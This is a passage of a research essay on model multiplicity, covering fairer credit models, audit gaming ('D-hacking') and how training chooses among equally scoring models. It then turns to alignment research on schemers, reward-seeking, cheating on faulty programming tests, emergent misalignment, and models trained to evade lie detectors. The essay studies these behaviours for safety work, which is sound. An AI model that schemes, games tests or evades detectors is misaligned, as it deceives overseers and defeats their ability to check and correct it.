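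An earlier version of the paper, *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), adds that a fairer model can serve the lender equally well and still harm borrowers, because a default may cost a borrower more than it costs the lender. Suppose utility is the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, and a new model raises the true positive rate from 70% to 80% and the false positive rate from 20% to 30%, with the extra loans going to the disadvantaged group. If λ is 1 for the lender and 2 for borrowers, the lender's utility stays at 0.5 while the borrowers' falls from 0.3 to 0.2. A court could prevent this by also requiring that the new model not lower borrowers' utility. If their exact λ is unknown, checking the two ends of a plausible range is enough, because utility changes linearly with λ.

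### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search. They trained many versions of a model, on random resamples of the data or with new seeds. From each draw of 100, they kept the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people, then tested it on another set. The table compares the average results for the chosen models with the average of the 100 models on Adult, a dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

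| Model and source of variation | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The gap shrank in every case, and for random forests the utility also rose. Changing only the random seed helped least. With random forests, the search usually did not select the model that was fairest on new people. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing a company merely because it considered and rejected a model that later proved fairer.

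On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 records, none of the changes was statistically significant. The chosen model had the smallest disparity on new people between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a model picked at random from the 100. The search had little data to use and little disparity to reduce, since the original disparity was already slight.

Dai and colleagues studied how much more a deliberate search could gain. They treat any list of yes-or-no decisions about the N people in a dataset as a model, and start from the most accurate list. If person i has a probability pᵢ of repaying, reversing the best decision about them lowers expected accuracy by |2pᵢ − 1|/N. With 1,000 people, the drop is 0.01 percentage points for someone with a 55% chance of repaying and 0.09 for someone with a 95% chance.

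To close a gap in approval rates, the method refuses borderline members of the favoured group and approves borderline members of the other group. It starts with the reversals that reduce accuracy least, and stops when the gap closes or the accuracy loss reaches the tolerance. Removing the whole gap lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and a health dataset, and by slightly more than two points on Adult.

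Models drawn at random from the same Rashomon sets were much less fair. Choosing among random draws still helped in some cases. On German Credit with a tolerance of two points, the fairest of 40 draws would typically have about 46% less disparity than the most accurate model. On the health dataset, random draws from the whole set helped little, and a search restricted to linear models did better.

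A company probably couldn't match the results of the deliberate search. The search starts from a list of decisions about known people, which by itself gives no way to judge new applicants. It also amounts to setting a different approval threshold for each group, and legal scholars disagree about whether companies may use protected characteristics in this way. However, Dai and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on one part of the Adult dataset also worked on another part, so the gains don't come only from fitting known cases.

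### Fair selections that the models miss

Organisations often have a fixed number of places to give out. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, note that an employer can choose ten people from 25 qualified applicants in over 3.2 million ways. These selections are all equally good if the employer cares only about filling the jobs with qualified people. However, even a large number of models may produce only a few of them.

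Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital that chooses 250 of 1,000 patients for extra care. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year, which was true of 32%. The researchers sampled Rashomon sets in four ways and, for each model, selected the 250 patients with the highest scores. One method, which perturbed the weights of neural networks, produced 999 models that selected only 54 different groups of patients.

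In all these selections, the chosen Black patients had more chronic illnesses on average than the chosen white patients, a sign that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Even in the fairest selections the models produced, the ratio of the Black patients' average to the white patients' averaged between 1.12 and 1.19, depending on the sampling method. The researchers constructed an equally useful selection with a ratio of 0.86. For each sampling method, between 15% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of its models.

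The constructed selection shows that fairness need not reduce the number of qualified patients who get care. It doesn't show that the hospital could have found that selection, because it used the patients' future illnesses, which no hospital could know. All the models learned from similar records, so if the records make some sick patients look healthy, choosing another model won't help much. Jain and colleagues recommend gathering more information about such patients and suggest other ways of turning scores into decisions, such as a weighted lottery.

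### Choosing a model that only looks fair

A company can also use the choice among equally accurate models to pass a fairness audit without becoming fairer. Suppose it has 100 models that all have a true gap of ten percentage points in approval rates between two groups. It measures each model on the 500 people from each group whose records the auditor will use. With approval rates near 50%, each measured gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be only about two points, and the company could submit that model. Similar models make similar decisions about the same people, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the audit would still understate the model's true gap.

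Laufer and colleagues note that Black, Gillis and Hall called this kind of manipulation "D-hacking". Plaintiffs can do it too, by searching for a model that happens to look fairer than the company's on applicants whose details they already have.

Regulators also have to allow for chance when they test whether a better model exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a statistical test that starts from the hypothesis that no other model could improve on the company's in accuracy for either group or in fairness without doing worse on another of these. A regulator would reject this hypothesis only if chance couldn't plausibly explain how far the data departed from it. Failing to reject it wouldn't prove that the company had the best model.

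More data of the same kind would reduce the role of luck, but other kinds of deception would still work. Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that make the same prediction in every case. An explanation of the first attributes its decisions to gender, and an explanation of the second to income and tax payments. A company could submit the second to an auditor who examines explanations. Black and colleagues also warn that multiplicity can hide intentional discrimination. For instance, a lender could deliberately choose a biased model and defend it as one of the most accurate.

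An auditor can remove the company's advantage from luck by collecting a new sample after the company has committed to a model. But the company may still know which situations the audit leaves out. In the hospital example, a vendor could expect the smudge model to pass an audit that used only the original scanner.

### Why these searches were feasible

The successful searches used criteria that a computer can calculate. An auditor can compare approval rates from a record of whom the model approved and which group each person belongs to, without knowing which approvals were correct. People may disagree about whether equal approval rates are the right goal, but once they agree on it, they can measure every candidate model the same way.

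A thorough search was possible because the models were small. A computer can score every sparse tree in a complete list, and a person can read the tree that scores best. The researchers also knew which population mattered and had a sample of it. The gains on the Adult dataset carried over to new people because those people came from the same dataset.

Once fixed, classifiers like these return the same answer to the same application, whether a lender submits it in an audit or in ordinary use. A language model may behave differently when its input shows signs of a test. Its developers also lack an agreed formula for alignment, a complete list of candidate models, and a representative sample of the unfamiliar situations that worry them most.

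## Can aligned and misaligned models perform equally well in training

A lender can define "equally good" with one measure of accuracy and one tolerance. A general-purpose language model has many measures, including its loss on pretraining text, the rewards it earns in post-training and its scores on benchmarks in programming, mathematics and other subjects. Ganesh and colleagues' proposal to use several measures, each with its own tolerance, suits this case. A developer could compare each candidate f with a reference model f₀, such as the one it would otherwise release, and count f as equally good if

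Lₖ(f) ≤ Lₖ(f₀) + εₖ for every measure k,

where Lₖ is the loss on measure k and εₖ is the tolerance for it. A reference model is more practical here than the best achievable score. Different models may hold the best score on different measures, and perhaps no single model comes close to all of them.

The tolerances determine how much capability the developer will give up for alignment. They can also exclude aligned models. Suppose models can pass some programming tests by cheating. The reference model cheats and passes 94% of the tests, while an honest model passes 90%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the honest model doesn't count as equally good. The developer could raise the tolerance to four points, but correcting the tests would be better.

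Worries about misaligned models with good scores depend on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: such a model exists, training is likely to reach it, and it would act differently in deployment. In the hospital example, a model that uses only the scanner's smudge exists and would fail on patients from other scanners, but training that starts from zero weights never reaches it.

### Agents that learned to go right

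An agent can earn full reward in training while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that went for the coin and an agent that simply went right would earn the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

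Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the game. Either the agent is pursuing some reward R, or it is a device d with no goal. Weighting each possible reward and device by its prior probability η gives

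p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. An agent that merely gets stuck or walks into enemies would fail the second condition.

The score alone can hide the problem by looking like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and reports that the agent got a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

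Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds, so choosing among retrained agents would probably not have yielded one that sought the coin. Such an agent would have earned as much reward, but training didn't produce one. They suggest that training tends to produce agents with substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one.

Changing the training levels worked much better. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels, and the agent went for coins anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a wider region around it. These agents needed more variety and kept using location as a guide until the region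 was quite large.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the researchers offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, so this preference came from the inductive bias of the training process.

### Different motives with the same training record

The agents in these games had no concept of being trained. A more capable model might understand its training, which would give it other ways to earn a high reward. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) predicts an AI's motives based on which ones lead to behaviour that training reinforces. A motive here is any internal computation that steers the AI towards actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. *Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research essay that extends Mallen and Shlegeris's work, describes three families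 of motive that can fit training about equally well.

- **Fitness-seekers** aim at being reinforced, or at something that leads directly to it, such as a high reward.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term aim and need influence after training to achieve it, so they earn a high reward as a means to that end.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives that together earn a high reward, such as passing tests in programming tasks and pleasing the user in conversation.

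Suppose a developer rewards a programming model for passing tests, some of which are faulty. Schemers, reward-seekers and kludges would all exploit the faulty tests, but they could behave very differently after deployment. A schemer would look for opportunities to gain lasting power. A reward-seeker might act as if it were still in training, which would make it easier to control. A kludge's behaviour would depend on which motives it contained, and many would carry on as before. Seeing a model cheat on a test is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with more power.

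When tests reward cheating, a model that does what its developers intended will score lower than all three. Training might still produce such a model, because it can't reinforce a cheat the model never tries. The behavioral selection model therefore includes a prior, which covers everything besides reward that makes some motives more likely than others, such as habits from pretraining. If several motives earn equal reward, the prior determines which is most likely, but it is the part of the behavioral selection model that researchers understand least.

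The model also leaves out changes in an AI's motives after training. An AI that reflects on its aims, or shares memories with other copies of itself, could develop motives that training never selected. In 2026, the model's proponents acknowledged that such reflection might be the main source of an advanced AI's motives.

### Counting possible schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument that training is likely to produce schemers because there are so many possible ones. It assumes that the model knows it is in training and that performing well there is a good way to gain power later. The argument goes as follows:

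1. To earn a high reward without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers intended.
2. A schemer can earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers with a high reward than possible non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

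The last step assumes that training produces each kind of goal roughly in proportion to how many goals of that kind there are. Carlsmith gives more weight to a vaguer version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless something about training prevents it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

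He also points out that training could quickly overcome a large imbalance between schemer and non-schemer goals. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, 100 updates could cancel the imbalance if each one halved the number of schemer goals still in contention. But this works only if the updates favour non-schemers, because updates that reward both equally would leave the ratio unchanged.

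Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They cite an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions answer every training example correctly. Practically all of them fail on new problems, yet trained networks do generalise. Networks can fail in this way, since researchers have deliberately trained "poisoned" image classifiers that get nearly all their training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones.

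Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer depends on how one draws the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, one can infer little from the number of possible goals without knowing something about how training selects among them. According to the post, such counts still provide some evidence, whereas Belrose and Pope conclude that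 the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their parody refutes the argument from simply counting goals, but it doesn't justify such a low probability of scheming. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on held-out data, while a schemer would do well on it. So the success of neural networks on held-out data doesn't show which of two models training favours when both do equally well there.

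Some readers of the essay defended a weighted count, in which simpler goals count for more. This version correctly predicts that networks learn addition, since the rule for adding is much simpler than a table of arbitrary answers. It could still favour schemers, because a schemer can have whatever long-term goal is simplest. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous, and that on one reasonable definition it means "likely", in which case the argument assumes its conclusion.

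Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model contains a goal that one could count separately from its behaviour. They compare this to philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. If the small black dots around the frog are nearly always flies, evolution can't determine whether it aims at flies or at black dots. They think this doesn't matter as long as the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. But the difference would matter in a place full of black dots that aren't flies, and AI developers worry most about situations that training didn't cover.

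### Volume in weight space

Training adjusts weights, so it makes more sense to count weight settings than to count goals. The volume hypothesis is that, among models that fit the data, training tends to find those whose behaviour takes up the most volume in the space of possible weights. In its simplest form, the hypothesis implies that if aligned and misaligned models fit equally well and take up volumes V_A and V_M, the odds that training produces an aligned one are V_A to V_M.

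Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the local volume of a trained network, which is the probability that random starting weights would fall in a certain region around it. The region contains all weights reachable in a straight line from the trained network without changing its predictions by more than a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at about one in 10^360,000,000.

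Scherlis and Belrose make such an estimate by picking random directions, finding the distance r in each direction at which the predictions change too much, and averaging rⁿ over the directions, where n is the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about 10^134,000 times the volume. Most of the volume may lie in a few directions that random sampling misses. They correct for this by sampling the flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

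The results fit the volume hypothesis. A poisoned image classifier took up less volume than a normal one, although both did well on the training data. The researchers hope volume estimates could eventually help detect scheming, but they didn't compare aligned and misaligned models.

Other experiments suggest that volume favours good solutions only when there are enough data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained classifiers of handwritten digits on 1%, 10% or all of a dataset. The classifier trained on all the data also fits the 1% sample, and it generalises far better than the one trained only on that sample. But the region around it where loss on the 1% sample stays low has much less volume, which may be why training on that sample never finds it. Adding data usually shrinks the volume around every solution, and shrinks it faster around solutions that generalise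 poorly.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with picking at random among all the networks that fit the training images. Gradient descent's advantage on new images generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. The networks had at most about 152,000 weights, each limited to two values. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, the volume hypothesis fails for networks that are very wide compared with their depth and holds for those that are very deep compared with their width.

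*You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes how a preference for simplicity could favour a misaligned model. Suppose a simple misaligned solution has a loss that is higher than a complex aligned solution's by Δℓ, and a complexity that is lower by Δλ. In the Bayesian theory the paper uses, the misaligned solution remains more probable as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ,

where n is the number of training examples. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.01, the aligned solution becomes more probable after about 9,100 examples. If the two solutions fit equally well, however, Δℓ is zero and no number of further examples of the same kind is enough. All this assumes that gradient descent has the same preferences as the Bayesian theory, which is itself a hypothesis.

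### Narrow and general misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment allows a more direct test of what training favours in language models. When researchers fine-tune a model on flawed examples from one narrow subject, it often starts to behave badly in general. A model that misbehaves only on that subject would also fit the examples. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model and compared them in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

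Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a generally misaligned model. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that often gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still gave misaligned answers to general questions. With enough good advice to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

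Turner, Soligo and colleagues succeeded in training models to give bad advice only about medicine by penalising changes to the models' predictions on other subjects. These narrow models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the penalty was too weak, some models seemed narrow at first but gave misaligned answers once the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights.

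The general solution did better on three comparisons. It reached a lower loss on the medical examples with a smaller change to the weights. It was also more robust to noise, which the researchers tested by replacing the learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − s²) x + s y,

where y is a random change at right angles to x and s sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more. Finally, when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

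So the two solutions had different training losses, even though they gave bad medical advice about equally often. One possible reason is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and a few failures can raise its average loss a lot. Suppose a general model always gives the flawed answer a probability of 0.8. Its loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A narrow model might give the flawed answer a probability of 0.82 on 99% of the examples and 0.001 on the 1% it fails to recognise as medical. Its average loss is then 0.27, even though it predicts better than the general model on 99% of the examples. This explanation is untested, and language models are normally good at recognising medical questions, which counts against it.

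Both of these solutions are misaligned, so the experiment doesn't show whether training favours aligned models over schemers. But it does suggest that training favours broad traits over conditional behaviour. That might count against scheming, since a schemer behaves well only until it has a good opportunity. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

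In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a better-aligned solution with an equally low training loss. They repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, changing the schedule that sets the size of the training steps over each run. None of the 29 schedules they report combined a similar or lower loss with meaningfully better alignment. The small differences they found shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that those differences were mostly due to chance.

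This is evidence against an easy fix, but it covers only one model and one dataset. All the runs also started from the same checkpoint, so a better-aligned solution may exist in a part of the Rashomon set that none of them reached. The starting model seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. Stopping fine-tuning early can preserve alignment, but the model then fits the new examples less well.

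### The cost of scheming

A schemer may perform slightly worse than an aligned model because it has to do extra reasoning. It must work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking for opportunities to act on that goal. However, its goal may be simpler and so take fewer weights to store. Carlsmith compares the two effects. If a model can perform 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and the extra reasoning takes ten, scheming uses 0.1% of them. If 1% of a model's weights store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, a schemer that needed one fewer concept would save only 0.0001% of its weights. Carlsmith warns that these are toy figures, but concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts performance more than the simpler goal helps.

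Such a small loss in performance could influence which model training produces, but it wouldn't reliably exclude schemers from the Rashomon set. A model that performed 0.1% worse would be well within a tolerance of one percentage point. The loss could be larger if the schemer also tried to sabotage its developers' work without getting caught. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase it further by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read.

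Training might also remove the extra reasoning a schemer uses to decide when to stop seeking reward. Redwood Research notes that a schemer never needs this reasoning during training, so it could be lost through disuse. The resulting model would simply seek reward, which would make it less dangerous than a schemer in some ways, but still misaligned.

Aligned models can be at a disadvantage too. When the reward is faulty, honesty may lower a model's score by several points, as in the programming tests example. That could easily outweigh the advantage of not having to scheme.

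### Training data that favour good conduct

Training data can rule out some misaligned models. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels kept agents that simply went right from earning full reward, which removed them from the Rashomon set. Developers can do the same whenever they can find situations in which aligned and misaligned models act differently and can tell which action is right.

Pretraining data can also make aligned models more likely without ruling out misaligned ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text with different amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding more about misaligned AI raised it noticeably. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. By changing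 the descriptions of AI in pretraining text, developers can therefore change the prior that determines which of several equally rewarded motives a model learns.

This is some of the best evidence that developers can influence the choice, but it comes from models far smaller than frontier systems. Also, the misalignment score measures behaviour, so a capable schemer could score well on it. Adding examples of good conduct to the training data has the same limit, since a schemer would imitate them to earn its reward. The examples may still make training less likely to produce a schemer, especially if the model learns from them before it understands that it is in training.

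## Is it better to select with an alignment test or to train on it?

An alignment test is any measurement of behaviour or internal activity that aligned models pass more often than misaligned ones. A developer can train on the test, for instance by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model fails, or select with it, by training several candidates without the test and keeping one that passes. Either way, the developer ends up with a model that passes, but the chance that this model is aligned can be very different.

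### MacDermott's argument

Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that selecting with an alignment test is much safer than training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on the wider debate, recounts his argument, including its numbers. In the argument's example, a developer has a list of training methods, most of them bad. Before any test, a model trained by a random method from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned, which is the base rate. The test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones.

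Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model which passes is aligned:

P(aligned | pass) / P(misaligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × [P(aligned) / P(misaligned)].

The first factor on the right is the test's likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. The second is the odds of alignment before the test, here 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Their product is 1, so a developer who trains candidates until one passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model.

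The drawback of selection is that the developer has to throw away the runs that fail. The share of candidates that pass is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the first pass takes 1/0.18, or about 5.6 runs on average. Three runs have only a 45% chance of producing a pass, and raising that chance to 95% takes 16 runs. If the developer runs out of money and deploys a model that failed, the chance that it is aligned is only about 1.2%.

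The calculation doesn't apply to training on the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test is close in weight space to a misaligned model that passes. A penalty for failing may then move the first model to the second. If every model passes after training, aligned or not, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of alignment stays at 10%.

MacDermott compares selecting with a test and training on it to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence will probably find one. But a poster that shows the sentence and offers a million pounds for a translation will mostly attract people who looked it up.

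The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about what gradient descent would do, and most of the disagreement is about that guess.

### Other base rates and other tests

The table applies the same calculation to other cases. Independent tests are ones whose mistakes are unrelated, so their likelihood ratios multiply.

| Base rate | Tests | Chance that a model which passes is aligned | Average runs until one passes |
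|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One that passes 90% of aligned and 10% of misaligned models | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Two such tests, independent | 90% | 11 |
| 1% | One such test | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | Three such tests, independent | 88% | 121 |
| 1% | One that passes 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models | 2% | 2.2 |

MacDermott accepts that selection achieves little in the last case, where aligned models are rare and only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass. Several good tests can make up for a low base rate, but the number of runs needed soon makes this too expensive for large models. The candidates also have to be equally capable, and if only half of the runs perform well enough, whether aligned or not, the average number of runs needed doubles in every case.

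Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a real alignment test on frontier models. A developer would have to estimate it on models similar to the candidates, because a test can work on one kind of misaligned model and fail on another. The UK's AI Security Institute reports a study of four lie detectors. On 31 models prompted to lie, ranging from two billion to a trillion weights, all four detectors improved as the models became more capable. But the detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on 13 models that researchers had trained to hide what they believed. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models and found that, on unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat a language model that had simply been asked to judge.

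### Candidates that succeed or fail together

The calculation also assumes that each new candidate has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. In practice, the same people would probably train all the candidates with similar methods on similar data. Alignment may turn out to be easy enough that many methods work, or so hard that almost none do.

Suppose the base rate is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, so the average is still 10%. A model that passes has a 68% chance of being aligned if the base rate is 19%, and an 8% chance if it is 1%. A developer who keeps training until a model passes will eventually get a pass in either case, so the overall chance that the passing model is aligned is the average of the two, about 38%.

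The missing 12 points come from the failures. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%, because an early pass is evidence that the base rate is high. Each failure is evidence that the base rate is low, and ten in a row are nearly six times as likely with the low base rate as with the high one. A model that passes after five failures therefore has a 38% chance of being aligned, which falls to 25% after ten failures and 12% after twenty.

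In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every candidate is aligned and a 90% chance that none is. Training new candidates until one passes the test then gives an aligned model 10% of the time, which is no better than having no test. When no candidate is aligned, the developer just keeps training until a misaligned one passes by mistake.

So a developer should count the failures and treat several in a row as a reason to change the method or stop. New seeds for the same method won't help if the method is at fault. This matters most for repeated post-training, which takes little compute but produces models with nearly the same weaknesses.

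### When training on the test does better

A 2025 reply to MacDermott points out that Bayes' rule applies however a model is trained, so the odds that a passing model is aligned are always the odds before the test times the likelihood ratio. Training on the test will usually lower the likelihood ratio by making the test less informative, but it may also raise the odds before the test by producing more aligned models. The result depends on which effect is larger.

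With MacDermott's numbers, selecting with the test gives a 50% chance that the chosen model is aligned. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so that the test is useless for selection. Training would still be better if it raised the base rate of alignment from 10% to 60%, but worse if it raised it only to 30%. In general, training on the test is better if it multiplies the odds of alignment by more than it divides the test's likelihood ratio. Keeping a test for selection is therefore much more useful when its likelihood ratio is 9 than when it is 2. With a ratio of 2, training would only have to raise the base rate from 10% to a little over 18% to do better.

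The reply also disputes the inference from weight space. Training won't necessarily take a failing model to a nearby misaligned model that passes, because the rest of the loss also affects the weights, and there may be aligned models nearby too. The timing of the test also matters. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fool the test, so a penalty for failing could shape the values it develops. If those values persist as the model becomes more capable, the penalty will have achieved something that a test at the end couldn't. If the developer applies the penalty late, when the model already has other aims, it might only teach the model to hide them.

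A similar argument favours selecting early in training, when a model is weaker and less able to fake a result, and discarding it wastes less compute. If the test works equally well a tenth of the way through training, MacDermott's 5.6 attempts use about as much compute as 1.5 full runs instead of 5.6. But the aligned candidate then has to stay aligned for the other nine tenths of training, which may include a lot of reinforcement learning.

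A developer who has the budget for only one training run can't select among candidates, and by the reply's reasoning has more to gain from training on the test. But a test kept out of training can still show that the one model is probably bad, which is useful only if the developer is willing not to deploy it.

Some tests are informative but bad to train on. Suppose a test counts the mistakes a model admits to, and aligned models tend to have fewer to admit. Penalising admissions would reward models for hiding their mistakes. That would be harder for honest models than for dishonest ones, so training on the test could lower the base rate of aligned models.

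The reply's most practical suggestion is to use spare runs to find out which methods work, rather than to draw again from the same list. If a fraction b of the models trained by a method are aligned, then 0.1 + 0.8b of its models pass MacDermott's test. If half of them pass, the method's base rate b is probably around 50%, and a new model that it produces has about a 90% chance of being aligned if it passes. The developer has then raised the base rate without putting the test into the loss.

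MacDermott's case for selection is strong when the candidates differ, training can easily produce models that fool the test, and there is money for several runs. The reply is right when training on the test changes the model itself and not only its score, or when there are too few runs for selection to work.

### How selection turns into optimisation

Choosing methods by their test results also lets the test influence training, though more slowly than a penalty does. The influence is small if a developer compares a few methods using many runs of each. But if the developer adjusts the data after every failure and keeps whatever raises the score, changes that help models pass will accumulate whether or not they make models aligned.

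Selecting a model with an alignment test is similar to choosing settings by performance on held-out data, as machine-learning developers often do. Developers can overfit to held-out data this way, but usually much less than a model overfits to its training data. This offers some reassurance that a modest search would not badly overfit to the alignment test, but the evidence comes from ordinary cases, in which the model is not trying to look good.

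A developer can also lose the protection of selection by keeping the highest scorer. Suppose 10% of candidates are aligned and score 90 out of 100, 1% are misaligned but score 100, and the rest score below 90. A developer who takes the first candidate to reach 90 gets an aligned one 91% of the time, however many attempts it takes. A developer who trains 100 candidates and takes the best gets an aligned one only 37% of the time, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is a misaligned candidate that scores 100. With 300 candidates, the chance of getting an aligned one falls to 5%. Measurement noise makes this problem worse.

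Choosing a fixed threshold in advance avoids the problem. So does using more than the score to decide how to respond to a failure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that when a test catches bad behaviour, developers could fix the flaw in the training task that rewarded it, or work out which general principle the model violated and teach that. This is meant to put less pressure on the model to hide things than a penalty would. Some pressure remains because developers will keep making changes until the test stops catching anything.

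### Training against lie detectors

Experiments can check whether training against a detector improves behaviour and whether the detector still works afterwards. The experiments below didn't also involve training many complete models and selecting among them, so they can't directly compare training with selection. They do show that training against a detector doesn't always produce a model that evades it.

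Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Their detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They imitated reviewers who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it, by assigning a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

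2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than the truth earns whenever t is above one third.

A model that lied at random would therefore do badly against even a mediocre detector. But models trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset. At 70%, the average lie gets a reward of −0.1, so lying raised the models' reward only because they had found kinds of lie that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, one model lied 8% of the time by the end of training.

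A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, which was fairly honest, also made honesty more likely. So did using DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't try out lies during training and learn which ones get past the detector. DPO kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. This partly fits MacDermott's picture, since training that could search more freely found a way around the detector more often.

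Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion weights. When the detector was set to catch 99% of the lies in the data, the rate of undetected lies after training was 34% for a model with one billion weights and 14% for the largest model. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still far more than one would expect from a detector that misses 1% of lies.

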